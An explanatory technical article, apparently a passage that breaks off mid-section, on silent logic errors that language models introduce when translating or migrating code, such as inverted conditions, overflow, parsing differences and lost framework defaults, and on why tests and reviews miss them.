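# Subtle logic errors in code translated by language models, and why tests and reviewers miss them

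## What code translation is and what it must preserve

Code translation means rewriting a program for another programming language, framework or library version while preserving its behaviour. Organisations translate code when a framework loses support, when the people who know the language retire, or when the language permits errors that a newer one is designed to prevent, as C permits memory errors that Rust is designed to prevent. Programmers used to do nearly all of this work by hand, with rule-based converters for some pairs of languages. Large language models (LLMs) now do some of it, and their translations sometimes compile, read well and pass their tests but compute something different from the original program.

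### Languages, frameworks and library versions

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) uses "code translation" to mean changing only the programming language. A model in the study translated Python's `i // 10`, which divides by ten and rounds down, into Java as `i / 10`, which drops the fraction when `i` is a whole number. Both give 1 when `i` is 17, but when `i` is −7, Python gives −1 and Java gives 0.

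A framework is ready-made code that runs an application and calls the application's own code at set points, such as when a web request arrives. A framework migration replaces that ready-made code, whether or not the language also changes. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) shows a piece of database code moving from Spring to Jakarta EE, two frameworks for business software in Java. The Spring version is a three-line interface, because the framework works out the database queries. The Jakarta EE version is fourteen lines long, with hand-written queries. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of what such a migration has to reproduce is work the old framework did for the application, such as representing errors or converting parameters. None of that work appears in the code the translator reads.

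A library is code that a program calls for a particular job, and a new version may remove or change functions the program uses. Version 2.0 of pandas, a Python library for tables of data, removed the `append` method, so `df.append(other)` has to become `pd.concat([df, other])`.

### How a model translates a program

The simplest method is to give the model the original program, ask once for the same program in the other language, and accept the output. Nothing guarantees that the output preserves the original's meaning. A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, follows fixed rules that preserve meaning. So does a converter such as C2Rust, one of the translators compared in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026). An LLM, by contrast, may give different code for the same prompt on two occasions. This difference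 is central to *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software security firm Trail of Bits.

Larger jobs go to a coding agent. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) defines an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop, for instance to read a file or run a command, until it considers its task done. The agent reads the original, writes the new code and compiles it, fixing any errors until the code compiles. It then runs tests and repairs the code until they pass or time runs out. Hong and colleagues allowed between 6 and 30 hours for each migration.

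*Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026) describes one such loop, used to translate a land surface model from Fortran to JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing. Climate scientists use such models to simulate soil and vegetation. The team had recordings of the Fortran modules' inputs and outputs. One agent translates a module. A second writes a test that feeds the recorded inputs to the new module and requires every output to match the Fortran output to within one part in ten thousand. If the test fails, a third agent diagnoses the discrepancy from the test output, edits the module and reruns the test, repeating this until the module passes or the system flags it for a person to inspect.

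Where nobody has recorded such data, a model can generate it. *BabelCoder* (2025) has the model write test inputs, runs the original program to get the expected outputs, and tests each repaired version on a new batch. Either way, the repair loop ends when the translation passes its tests, so it removes only the faults that those tests detect.

### What counts as the same behaviour

A translation should be behaviourally equivalent to the original program, which means it gives the same observable results on every input for which the original's behaviour is defined. Ordinary testing can only sample these inputs. Even a function that takes a single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

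What belongs in O depends on who uses the program and how. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, re-tested the published output of eleven translation systems, comparing return values for single functions. For whole programs, the comparison covered printed output, error messages, files written to disk and the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes to signal success or failure. For applications that serve web pages, Pavuluri and colleagues compared web addresses, responses, screen flows, the handling of invalid input and lasting changes to stored data. They avoided tests of individual classes because a framework migration is supposed to rearrange those.

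A translation must preserve timing where someone depends on it. The Trail of Bits essay gives the example of cryptographic code, which has to take the same time whatever the input, since an attacker could otherwise work out secrets from the delays.

The standard for preserving behavior allows some latitude. In four of the eleven systems, Hassnain treated floating-point results as equal if they agreed to about one part in a million, and a difference in error messages alone did not count as a defect. Hong and colleagues failed a run for a single wrong check, which can be a serious defect. When a website was moved from the framework Vue to React, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The remaining check was on the home page's address, which settles at `/#/` in the original but stayed at `/` in the translations. That difference breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site.

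### Undefined behaviour and bugs in the original

The C language leaves the effect of some operations undefined, so a program that performs them may do anything. The Trail of Bits essay gives a C function that returns `n + 1`. Three leading models were asked to translate it into Python, and all three kept `n + 1`. When `n` is the largest integer that its C type can hold, the addition overflows and the C behaviour is undefined, whereas Python produces a larger number. The essay counts this as a change of meaning, but under the definition above it is not one, because the input lies outside D. Hassnain's rule leads to the same conclusion, because it allows any result from the Rust where the C has undefined behaviour.

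The essay's point about intent is stronger. The programmer may have known that such a large input would never arrive, or may have checked what their compiler does on overflow and relied on it elsewhere in the program. The function looks the same in both cases, so someone who knows the system has to decide which is true.

Even the permissive rule takes effort to apply. Hassnain counted a difference only on inputs where the C program passed checks for memory errors and undefined operations, and gave the same results at three levels of compiler optimisation and under both conventions for storing characters. The C standard leaves some matters, such as the size of certain integers, for each compiler to decide and document. On these matters, Hassnain treated the settings of two common compilers as part of the original program.

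Bugs in the original code are a separate problem, because its behaviour is well defined but wrong. Hassnain still used the C as the reference, so when the Rust was right and the C was wrong in one library, that counted as a defect. One reason for this strictness is that other software may depend on the bug. Another is that if translators fix bugs as they go, nobody can tell from a difference in output whether it is a fix or a mistake. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Translating C To Rust* that full equivalence can take a great deal of effort and may even defeat the purpose of migrating. They treat the degree of equivalence as a policy decision for the software's owners. The two positions are compatible if the owners preserve known bugs by default and write down any exceptions before the translation starts.

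### Faults that announce themselves and faults that do not

Pan and colleagues sorted failed translations by outcome. Some did not compile, some crashed, a few never finished running, and the rest finished but gave a wrong result. With the models of 2023, most failures were compilation errors. These are the easiest to fix, because the compiler identifies the offending line and the agent can repair it. A crash is almost as obvious if it happens during testing.

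A semantic fault is a mistake that leaves the code valid but makes it behave differently from the original. Some semantic faults crash the program on particular inputs. Others are a harder problem because they change its results without an error message. Hassnain found one of these in a translation of `tail`, a Unix tool that prints the end of a file. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes, but the translation printed the last three lines. The translation system had logged this code as passing.

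A clean compile is weak evidence that a translation preserves behaviour. When Pavuluri and colleagues tested agents on whole applications, the strongest, which used a model from early 2026, produced translations that compiled 87% of the time and started up 40% of the time, but passed only 12% of the behavioural tests. Results vary a good deal by task and quickly become outdated. In August 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that 252 of 520 runs completed the migration but broke behaviour. In November, *XStack* (2026) described a narrower task, moving machine-learning code from PyTorch to JAX on the same type of hardware, as nearly solved.

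An inverted condition is a yes-or-no test, such as the one after an `if`, that always gives the opposite result from the test in the original code. A translation that has `if expired` instead of `if not expired` still compiles, but it always takes the wrong one of the two paths.

### Tests, oracles and review

A test runs code on a chosen input and checks what happens. The check is usually an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, such as `assert total([2, 3]) == 5`. A program's test suite is its collection of tests.

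A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's output is correct. It can be an assertion. In translation, it can also be the original program, which saves the team from writing a separate specification. Hong and colleagues obtained 130,118 checks for their twenty migrations by running the original programs and recording the results. A good oracle does not help if the check ignores part of its result. In one translation that Hassnain examined, the test printed a failure message but exited with the success code, and the translation system looked only at the exit code.

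Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches (the alternative paths out of a decision such as an `if`) that a test suite runs. Low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is less informative because a test can run a line without checking what the line did.

Mutation testing measures this more directly. A tester plants small faults in a program, one at a time, such as changing `<` to `<=` or adding one to a constant, and reruns the tests after each one. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch. Hassnain used mutation testing to check how far to trust the re-testing. The tests caught 91% of planted faults for one translation system and 20% for another. For the second system, the tests missed 935 faults that Hassnain could not show to be harmless, and 619 of those were in code that the test inputs never reached.

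Code review involves no running at all. Another programmer, or a model, reads the change before it joins the main body of code.

### Human translators

People make these mistakes too. In October 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu shipped a new version with basic command-line tools that programmers had rewritten in Rust. One of these tools, `date`, should print when a file last changed if it is run as `date -r` followed by the file's name. A bug report to Ubuntu showed it printing the current date instead. *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug* (Rainer-Harbach, 2025) describes how a daily script used that date to work out how long ago the last upgrade had run, always got zero, and so never started another. The Rust tools are a new implementation rather than a line-by-line translation, but the bug was silent in the same way.

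Li and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on human translators. They asked computer security students to translate C programs of roughly 300 to 550 lines into Rust within 20 days, and to write tests covering at least 85% of the original's lines. Of the 31 finished translations, 26 passed tests with that coverage. The researchers then compared each translation with its C original on new, automatically generated inputs. All 31 translations contained differences in logic, not counting differences caused by text encoding or Rust's safety checks.

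But this is a poor baseline for comparing people with models. The students were new to Rust, and 31 of the 33 participants had tried using LLMs for help. The two LLM-based translators in the same study, both from 2024, produced no program that ran, so there is no fault rate to compare with the students'.

Whether current models introduce more silent faults than competent programmers translating the same code is an open question, because good comparisons are scarce. Tadesse and colleagues compared human-written Rust versions of seven programs with three automatic ones, but they counted code-quality warnings, which do not establish whether the programs behave like the originals. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in model solutions to programming problems than in human ones. That result may not carry over to translation, which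 requires the different skill of reproducing what existing code does, including its oddities. The Trail of Bits essay claims that models are still far from matching the human error rate, but it gives no figures.

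## The kinds of semantic fault that translation introduces

Semantic faults fit fairly well into six groups, based on what went wrong in the code. The grouping helps with testing because each kind of fault appears on different inputs. For example, it may take a very large value to expose a mistake about number types, but only a stray space to expose one about parsing. Many of the examples below come from Hassnain's re-test of C programs that models had translated into Rust. The code is shortened and some names are simplified.

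### Changed conditions and boundaries

A translation can change the condition that controls a loop or a branch so that it differs from the original on only some inputs. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifier*, give an example from a programming puzzle. The Java original has this loop:

```java
for (int j = 1; count - j >= 0; j++) { ... }
```

ChatGPT and three other models all translated it into Python as:

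```python
for j in range(1, count + 1): ...
```

Java checks `count - j >= 0` before every pass, whereas Python computes the range once, before the first pass. The two loops behave the same as long as the body doesn't change `count`. If the body subtracts `j` from `count` and `count` starts at 3, the Java loop runs twice and the Python loop runs three times.

Empty input is another common boundary case. A `do … while` loop in C runs its body once before checking its condition. Zopfli, a compression program, relies on this to write a final block of output even when there is nothing to compress. A Rust translation that Hassnain examined writes nothing in that case. Its developers reported testing it on a million random inputs, but all of them were at least ten characters long.

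Translation can also reverse an operator. Two C functions in the re-test computed `(1 << len) - 1`, which gives a number whose lowest `len` bits are all ones (7 when `len` is 3). The translations had `(1 >> len) - 1` instead. Shifting right turns the 1 into 0, and subtracting 1 from an unsigned 0 goes below the type's minimum, so the Rust program stops with an error. A reversed comparison usually doesn't cause a crash, because the program can run either branch.

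### Number types and overflow

Every fixed-size number type has a largest value, and languages differ on what happens when a calculation exceeds it. Copying `n + 1` from C into Python, as in the Trail of Bits example, is acceptable for signed integers, because C leaves their overflow undefined. It is wrong for unsigned integers, because C wraps the value round to zero and Python does not.

```c
uint32_t inc(uint32_t n) { return n + 1; }   // 4294967295 gives 0
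```

```python
def inc(n): return n + 1                     # 4294967295 gives 4294967296
```

Rust causes a different problem, because it can treat overflow as an error. In one of Hassnain's cases, a multiplication that wraps around in C stops the Rust program. Eight other C functions returned a 64-bit integer. Six of their Rust translations returned a 32-bit integer, which overflows, and the other two computed a wrong value.

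The most striking number-type fault in the re-test came from FLOURINE, a translation system from 2024. The C function packs four bytes into one 32-bit number by shifting each byte into its own position:

```c
return o1 | (o2 << 8) | (o3 << 16) | (o4 << 24);
```

```rust
let o1 = o1 as u32;
let o2 = o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32;
let o3 = o3.wrapping_shl(16) as u32;
let o4 = o4.wrapping_shl(24) as u32;
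o1.wrapping_add(o2).wrapping_add(o3).wrapping_add(o4)
```

The C code widens each byte to a larger type before shifting it, while the Rust version shifts first and widens afterwards. On an 8-bit number, `wrapping_shl` shifts by the remainder after dividing the shift distance by eight, which is zero for 8, 16 and 24. The bytes are therefore left unshifted, and the function adds the four together. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C code returns 775,475,992 and the Rust version returns 337. FLOURINE's check caught this fault and rejected the file, but the released collection still includes it among the successes.

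Some operators and functions look the same in two languages but follow different rules. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) points to the remainder operator `%` and to rounding. `-7 % 3` is 2 in Python but −1 in Java and C. Python's `round(2.5)` gives 2, because Python rounds a tie to the nearest even number, while C's `round` gives 3. These differences are easy to miss because the translated line can match the original character for character.

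### Input parsing

Standard functions for converting text to numbers differ in how strict they are. C's `strtol` skips leading whitespace and stops at the first character that can't be part of the integer. Rust's `parse` accepts the text only if all of it is a valid number.

```c
int n = strtol(text, NULL, 10);    // " 12" gives 12, "3.14" gives 3
```

```rust
let n: i32 = text.parse()?;        // " 12" and "3.14" both give an error
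```

About half of the 57 defects that Hassnain found in the output of one system, ACTOR, were of this kind. ACTOR had counted 26 of its defective translations as correct, and 14 of those differed from the original C only in how they parsed numbers. Some of these differences can appear on ordinary input, such as a number with a leading space in a file with aligned columns.

Translation can also change how a program parses dates. Hong and colleagues describe a Go library for YAML, a format for configuration files, that agents had to rewrite in Zig. Go's date parser accepts a comma as the decimal separator, so the original library parses `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a time. One Zig version treats it as ordinary text.

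A translation can also erase a distinction that the original made. In libcsv, a C library for comma-separated files, one setting makes the library report an empty field as missing but a pair of quotation marks as an empty piece of text:

```text
a,,b       the middle value is missing
a,"",b     the middle value is present but empty
```

GPT-4o's Rust version gave the value a type that cannot represent "missing", so the program using the library could no longer distinguish the two lines. In a translation of the compression tool bzip2, every input byte of 128 or above became 255. Plain English text contains no such bytes, so a test using only that would not trigger the fault, but an image or an accented name in a common encoding would.

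### Dropped arguments and state

Sometimes the translation receives a piece of information and never uses it. One C function in the re-test appends the first `len` bytes of a string to a buffer:

```c
buffer_append_n(buffer_t *self, const char *str, size_t len) {
    ...
    strncat(self->data, str, len);
```

```rust
pub fn buffer_append_n(b: &mut buffer_t, data: &[u8], _len: size_t) -> c_int {
    let len = data.len();
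```

The Rust version ignores the length the caller passes and uses the length of the whole string. Appending one byte of "hello" therefore adds "h" in C and "hello" in Rust. The underscore in `_len` switches off the compiler warning about an unused argument, which would have been a useful clue. The translation passed all 14 of the translation system's tests for the library, but none of them called this function.

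The fault in `tail`, which printed three lines when the user asked for three bytes, arose in a similar way. The original records the user's choice in a global variable, which the rest of the program reads later. In outline, the translation did this:

```c
count_lines = false;       // changes the global variable
```

```rust
let by_lines = false;      // sets a new local variable, which then disappears
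```

The code that reads the option looks reasonable by itself, so only someone who knows that another function depends on the global variable would notice the mistake. In the same set of tools, the translated `head` dropped the last partly filled block of data when it read another program's output.

### Added and misplaced statements

A translation may contain something that the original does not. A common reason for adding code is to get an unfinished program to compile. A stub, for example, is a placeholder that returns a fixed answer until someone writes the real function. Hassnain found one left in a program that calculates poker odds, where it returned `true` for every card. With invented names, the pattern looks like this:

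```c
int matches(int card) { return hand[card]; }
```

```rust
fn matches(card: usize) -> bool { true }
```

The bzip2 translation added 5,000 zero bytes to the start of every compressed file. The ordinary bzip2 program rejects such files. The translators' check missed the fault because it first passed the output through a recovery tool, which removed the extra bytes.

Misplaced statements are harder to see because the translation still contains every statement from the original. The byte-packing fault is partly of this kind, since the `as u32` conversion is present but comes one step too late.

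Some additions are improvements. In 12 of the 160 defects in the re-test, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a previously recorded answer, while the C code behaved differently.

A few faults fit none of these groups. For example, one C function returns the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1). Its Rust translation adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n², so for n = 3 it returns 9 instead of 15. No difference between C and Rust explains the error. The model seems to have replaced the formula with a more familiar series.

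### Framework defaults and lifecycles

Hong and colleagues give a small but clear example of behaviour lost along with the old framework. It comes from ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages. Agents had to move it from Gin to chi, two frameworks for web services in Go. The server accepts uploads either as a web form or as raw data, and it chooses between them by looking at the request's `Content-Type` header. In outline:

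```go
// Gin: the framework cuts the header at the first space or semicolon
if c.ContentType() == "multipart/form-data" { handleForm() } else { handleRaw() }
```

```go
// chi: the translated code cuts the header only at a semicolon
kind, _, _ := strings.Cut(header, ";")
if kind == "multipart/form-data" { handleForm() } else { handleRaw() }
```

Suppose a request has the header `multipart/form-data ; boundary=x`, with a space before the semicolon. Gin's rule removes the space before the comparison, so the server treats the upload as a form. The translated rule leaves the space in, so the comparison fails and the server treats the form as raw data. The `if` condition is the same in both versions, and the person who wrote the benchmark's tests did not know that the framework removes the space either.

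An application's lifecycle consists of the points, from startup to shutdown, at which the framework runs the application's code. Pavuluri and colleagues describe how a migration affects these points in DayTrader, a sample stock-trading application that exists in two Java frameworks, Spring and Quarkus. Moving it from Spring to Quarkus means replacing Spring's startup and timer annotations with their Quarkus equivalents. These edits are small, but they determine when the application fills its database and starts its background work.

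Programs also rely on operating system behaviour that their source code doesn't state. In one of its modes, the database engine SQLite keeps two helper files next to a database, and it removes both when the user switches back to the older mode. An agent adapted SQLite to run under WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, and the adapted version removed only one of the files.

### How often models make each kind of mistake

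The published counts use different categories, so they don't show how common each of these six groups is, but they give a rough idea of how often logic errors occur compared with other failures.

Pan and colleagues published the first large count of translation bugs, which is now mainly of historical interest. Eight people spent 630 hours labelling GPT-4's failed translations and sorted 1,748 bugs into 15 categories. Notable difficulties included choosing a data type that preserves the original's behaviour and finding or rebuilding an equivalent library function. Across all seven models in the study, 77.8% of failures were compilation errors, and only 13.4% were programs that finished with a wrong answer. Those proportions mostly reflect how weak the models of 2023 were. A model that rarely makes compilation errors will have a larger share of wrong answers among its failures, even if it fails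 less often overall.

A more recent count has a similar problem. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven techniques on five programming languages, but only one of the techniques, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is at all recent. Of the other ten, four were pre-LLM or small code models (the oldest from 2021), four were methods built around an LLM, and two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

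The team labelled 570 failed translations of single methods and 150 of whole classes (groups of related methods and data). Logical errors made up 27.46% of the method failures. Another 49.37% were "static semantic errors", such as giving a function the wrong arguments or referring to a name that does not exist. A compiler usually rejects these, so most are not semantic faults despite their name. Static semantic errors made up 70.67% of the class failures, so logical errors and all other kinds together made up less than 30%.

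A class has more connections between its parts, so its translation can fail to compile in more ways. A translation that fails to compile may also contain a logic error, which stays hidden because the code never runs. We therefore can't conclude that logic gets easier as the code gets longer.

### Failures in framework migration

ScarfBench, by Pavuluri and colleagues, provides the most detailed breakdown for framework migration. It has 34 Java applications. Twenty-nine focus on a single layer, such as storing data or handling web requests, and five are complete applications, such as DayTrader or a veterinary clinic system. Java experts wrote a version of each application by hand in Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. Migrating each application from each framework to the other two gives 204 tasks, and 1,331 tests check the results.

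Five agents attempted each task once, with a written guide to the task's pair of frameworks. The figures below are percentages. A translation that failed to compile or start scored zero on its tests.

| Agent and model | Complete applications: compiled / started / tests passed | Single-layer applications: compiled / started / tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87 / 40 / 12 | 93 / 28 / 7 |
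| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 / 7 / 0 | 87 / 61 / 15 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 27 / 10 / 2 | 79 / 52 / 14 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 57 / 7 / 0 | 72 / 52 / 14 |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5-397B | 50 / 10 / 3 | 74 / 36 / 11 |

Only one of the 204 tasks produced a translation that passed every test. Claude Code's compile rates of 87% and 93% should be treated with some caution, because the paper's separate results for the six directions average 63% and 69%. The scores date from May 2026, and newer models have since replaced all five. By August, Hong and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on other migrations.

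The guides helped agents produce code that compiled, but helped less with making it behave correctly. Without a guide, Claude Code compiled fewer of the single-layer applications but passed more of their tests, 12% against 7% with one. The test pass rate also depended on the target framework. It was 14% for migrations to Quarkus, 12% for Spring and 2% for Jakarta EE, where 57% of attempts did not compile.

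Experts read failed attempts and drew up 13 categories of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then assigned the failures to these categories, and the experts decided the cases where the two models disagreed. The last column shows how the five agents varied on the single-layer applications, as a percentage of the failures at that stage.

| Stage | Category | What went wrong | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
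| Build | Dependency resolution | A required library or version was unavailable | 27–79 |
| Build | Code compilation | The compiler rejected the code | 1–48 |
| Build | Project structure | Files or modules were missing or in the wrong place | 4–9 |
| Build | Maven plugin | A step in the Java build tool Maven failed | 16–23 |
| Start | Resource or artifact | The launch command or application could not find a file | 14–40 |
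| Start | Configuration or startup | Settings were invalid, or a feature did not exist in the new framework | 22–50 |
| Start | Network or timeout | A database or other service was unreachable, or startup took too long | 4–40 |
| Start | Container exit | The application crashed before it was ready | 4–21 |
| Start | Wiring, database or class loading | The framework could not supply an object, use the database or find a class | 4–17 |
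| Test | Missing endpoint | A web address from the original did not exist | 15–37 |
| Test | Server error | The application failed while answering | 0–10 |
| Test | Wrong content | The answer differed from the expected one | 19–25 |
| Test | Network or infrastructure | The test could not reach the application or read its reply | 33–62 |

"Wrong content", the category closest to a silent semantic fault, covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the failures at the test stage. For four of the five agents, the largest category at that stage was network or infrastructure. One frequent cause was a wrong port number, which identifies where on a machine a program listens for requests. The translated application listened on port 9080, as Jakarta EE applications in the benchmark do, while the tests sent requests to port 8080. This is a real migration mistake, but it takes one line to fix and doesn't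 show whether the application's logic is right. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these agents could not finish a migration unaided, but much weaker evidence about how often they got the logic wrong.

### Failures that come from the evaluation

Some reported failures come from the evaluation rather than the translation. Rabbi and colleagues used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, all fairly old models, on 6,164 translation problems. GPT-4o failed about 600 of them, and the team inspected 150 of those failures by hand. They attributed a failure to the evaluation if the program passed after they changed only the setup.

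Several causes were mundane. The evaluation scripts left out `-lm`, an option that C programs using mathematical functions may need at build time. Correct Python versions exceeded time limits set for fast C++ programs. In one benchmark, a model had converted the Python tests into Java and made mistakes in roughly 5–10% of cases, so correct translations failed faulty tests. Another benchmark had four incorrect test cases.

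The paper calls the number of such failures significant but gives no overall share, so nobody can use it to correct earlier figures. The finding is still relevant to the count by Pan and colleagues, because both teams drew their programs from the same benchmarks. Missing build options may have caused some of the compilation errors in that count. Faulty test conversions are less of a concern, since Pan and colleagues translated those tests by hand.

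### What the counts leave out

False failures make translation look worse than it is. Listing only the faults found through failed tests has a larger effect in the other direction, because it leaves out every fault the tests missed. Those faults matter most once a translation is in use, since someone has already accepted it.

The number of faults a study finds therefore depends partly on its tests. Pan and colleagues found that programs with more tests failed more often, with a correlation between 0.64 and 0.85 depending on the model. GPT-4 succeeded on 82.0% of translations from a benchmark with one test per program, and on 61.5% from a benchmark with many more. The second benchmark's programs may have been harder, but single tests probably let some wrong translations through.

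The content of the tests matters as well as their number. One written scenario for DayTrader requires a purchase of 100 shares to create an order, charge a $24.95 fee and reduce the user's balance by the right amount. The automated test for the Quarkus version enters 10 shares, clicks the Buy button, and passes if the resulting page contains "order", "confirmation", "error" or "buy". A translation that charged no fee would pass this test, and so would one that displayed an error message. If the condition for charging the fee were inverted, the mistake would not appear in any of the 13 categories.

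Hong and colleagues give some idea of how much a good fixed test suite can miss. In their study, 88 migrations actually replaced the old technology and passed every prepared check, often thousands of them. Six AI agents then had an hour each to look for a case where the original and new versions behaved differently. The agents found such a case in 60 of the 88 migrations, and successful agents typically took about 17 minutes.

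That figure doesn't apply directly to translated code, because 41 of the 60 were changes of build tools or of the underlying platform, where the product's code stays largely the same and the difference may be in how the software is packaged. Among migrations to a new language or framework, 37 passed every prepared check, and the agents found a difference in 19 of them. The examples the study describes, such as the comma in a date and the extra space in a header, depend on unusual inputs that the test writers had not thought of.

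## How a condition comes to be inverted

Unlike many of the faults described so far, which appear only on unusual inputs, an inverted condition can give the wrong answer on the most ordinary ones. Changing a single operator is enough to invert a condition. One way this can happen is that the old and new systems define the same yes-or-no value in opposite ways, so that true in one means false in the other.

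### An access rule written from the other side

Suppose a web application lets people open a document if they are administrators or if they have a share link that has not expired. Its framework asks the application when to allow a request:

```python
def allow(admin, has_link, expires_at, now):
    return admin or (has_link and expires_at >= now)
```

The team moves to a framework where the function returns true when a request should be refused. The new function must be true exactly when the old one is false, so the translation starts by putting `not` in front of the whole rule. De Morgan's laws then allow the outer brackets to be removed, because "not (P or Q)" is the same as "not P and not Q", and "not (P and Q)" is the same as "not P or not Q".

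```text
not (admin or (has_link and expires_at >= now))
not admin and not (has_link and expires_at >= now)
not admin and (not has_link or not (expires_at >= now))
not admin and (not has_link or expires_at < now)
```

Each line is equivalent to the one above it. The last step works because a time that is not at or after `now` must be before it.

The result differs from the original rule in five places. Two terms have gained a `not`, `or` has become `and`, `and` has become `or`, and `>=` has become `<`. The fault appears when the translator makes the other four changes but copies the comparison:

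```python
def refuse(admin, has_link, expires_at, now):
    return not admin and (not has_link or expires_at >= now)   # should be <
```

| Who is asking | Original | Correct translation | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Other user, no link | refused | refused | refused |
| Other user, valid link | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Other user, expired link | refused | refused | allowed |

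Only the comparison is inverted, so the rule still works for administrators and for people without a link. A cruder mistake, such as negating nothing, would be easier to spot because the application would refuse administrators and admit people with no link. Omitting the brackets causes a narrower fault. Python applies `and` before `or`, so `not admin and not has_link or expires_at < now` refuses an administrator whose link has expired.

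Even the correct derivation can go wrong in its last step, because some values are neither before nor after `now`. In JavaScript, a link record with no expiry date may hold `undefined`, and both `undefined >= now` and `undefined < now` are false. The original rule would refuse a user with such a link, but the derived rule would let that user in. Wrapping the original rule in `!( … )` avoids the problem but is harder to read.

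### Conventions that differ between systems

Some inversions involve no algebra. The translator copies a value or a condition unchanged, and the new system gives it the opposite meaning.

PyTorch uses two opposite conventions for attention masks. Attention is the step in which a language model weighs the parts of a text against each other, and a mask marks which parts it may use. `True` blocks a position in the mask for `nn.MultiheadAttention`, but includes it in the mask for the newer function `scaled_dot_product_attention` and in Flax, a library for building neural networks in JAX. Code that moves from the older interface to either of the others therefore has to flip the mask. A mask copied unchanged has the right shape and type, so it may not cause an error, but if it was meant to hide later words from the model, it now leaves only those words visible.

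Functions that filter a list have the same problem. C++ and Rust both accept a test for each item, but C++ removes the items that pass and Rust keeps them:

```cpp
std::erase_if(links, expired);            // removes the expired links
```

```rust
links.retain(|link| expired(link));       // keeps only the expired links
```

A heap is a data structure that returns items in order of priority. Python's `heapq.heappop` returns the smallest item, whereas C++'s `priority_queue` and Rust's `BinaryHeap` return the largest by default. A Python scheduler that picks the earliest deadline will pick the latest one after a literal translation into Rust. Python programmers who want the largest number first often negate each number before storing it. A Rust translation that keeps the negation returns the smallest number first.

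Zero causes trouble because C and Python treat it as false, while some functions return it for "equal" or "success". C's `strcmp` returns zero when two strings are equal, so `if (!strcmp(role, "admin"))` means "if the role is admin", despite the exclamation mark. Command-line programs return zero when they succeed. The shell follows that convention in its own `if`, but Python does not:

```sh
if grep -q admin users.txt; then ...                               # runs if grep finds "admin"
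```

```python
if subprocess.call(["grep", "-q", "admin", "users.txt"]): ...      # runs if it doesn't
```

Ruby and Perl have the keyword `unless`, which means "if not". The negation must cover the whole condition, so `unless admin || owner` becomes `if (!(admin || owner))`. Without the inner brackets, `!admin || owner` is true for every owner, so code meant to reject only users who are neither admins nor owners rejects owners too. Translating COBOL's `PERFORM UNTIL` into a `while` loop also requires negating the condition, because `PERFORM UNTIL` stops when its condition becomes true and `while` stops when its condition becomes false.

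SQL, the standard language for database queries, is harder to translate correctly because its conditions can be true, false or unknown. Comparing anything with `NULL`, the marker for a missing value, gives unknown, and a `WHERE` clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true.

```sql
SELECT name FROM users WHERE id NOT IN (4, NULL);      -- returns nobody
```

```python
[u.name for u in users if u.id not in (4, None)]       # returns everyone except user 4
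```

Without the `NOT`, the query returns only user 4. A condition and its negation can both reject the same row, so a translator who treats `NOT IN` as the opposite of `IN` will mistranslate some programs in either direction.

Official documentation covers all these conventions, but they are often invisible in the line of code that the translator has to rewrite.

### Why a model might copy the comparison

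A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or part of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. Suppose it has written `not admin and (not has_link or expires_at`. Both `<` and `>=` are plausible next, since programmers often write `expires_at < now` before refusing something and `expires_at >= now` before allowing it. The original code in the prompt has `>=`, and copying from the original is the right choice for much of a translation, including most names and constants.

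There is some evidence that models copy too much. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that differences in syntax caused 24% to 30% of the failed translations they examined, depending on the model. Models often kept the original language's syntax where the new language did not allow it. One model carried Python's `for … else` loop into Java, which doesn't have one. A compiler rejects that mistake, but it accepts a copied `>=` even when it is wrong in the new code.

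The way the line is written may also contribute to the error. Negating `admin` or `has_link` means adding `not`, while negating the comparison means replacing its operator. A line with two `not`s can therefore look fully negated even if the comparison hasn't changed.

All of this is conjecture for inverted conditions. A simple, direct test would be to have models translate the same rules into one framework where conditions specify when to allow an action and another where they specify when to refuse it, then count the wrong comparisons in each. No published experiment does this, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

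### Evidence from related tasks

The oldest useful measurement covers simple bugs in general. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected 16,899 one-statement mistakes that Java programmers had made and later fixed. They gave models the code leading up to each mistake and had them continue it. Codex Davinci, the largest model in the study, reproduced the programmer's bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, and wrote something else in the remaining cases. It assigned the bugs and the fixes about equal probability, so its confidence did not indicate which was right. With an automatically generated comment describing the correct code, it reproduced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes.

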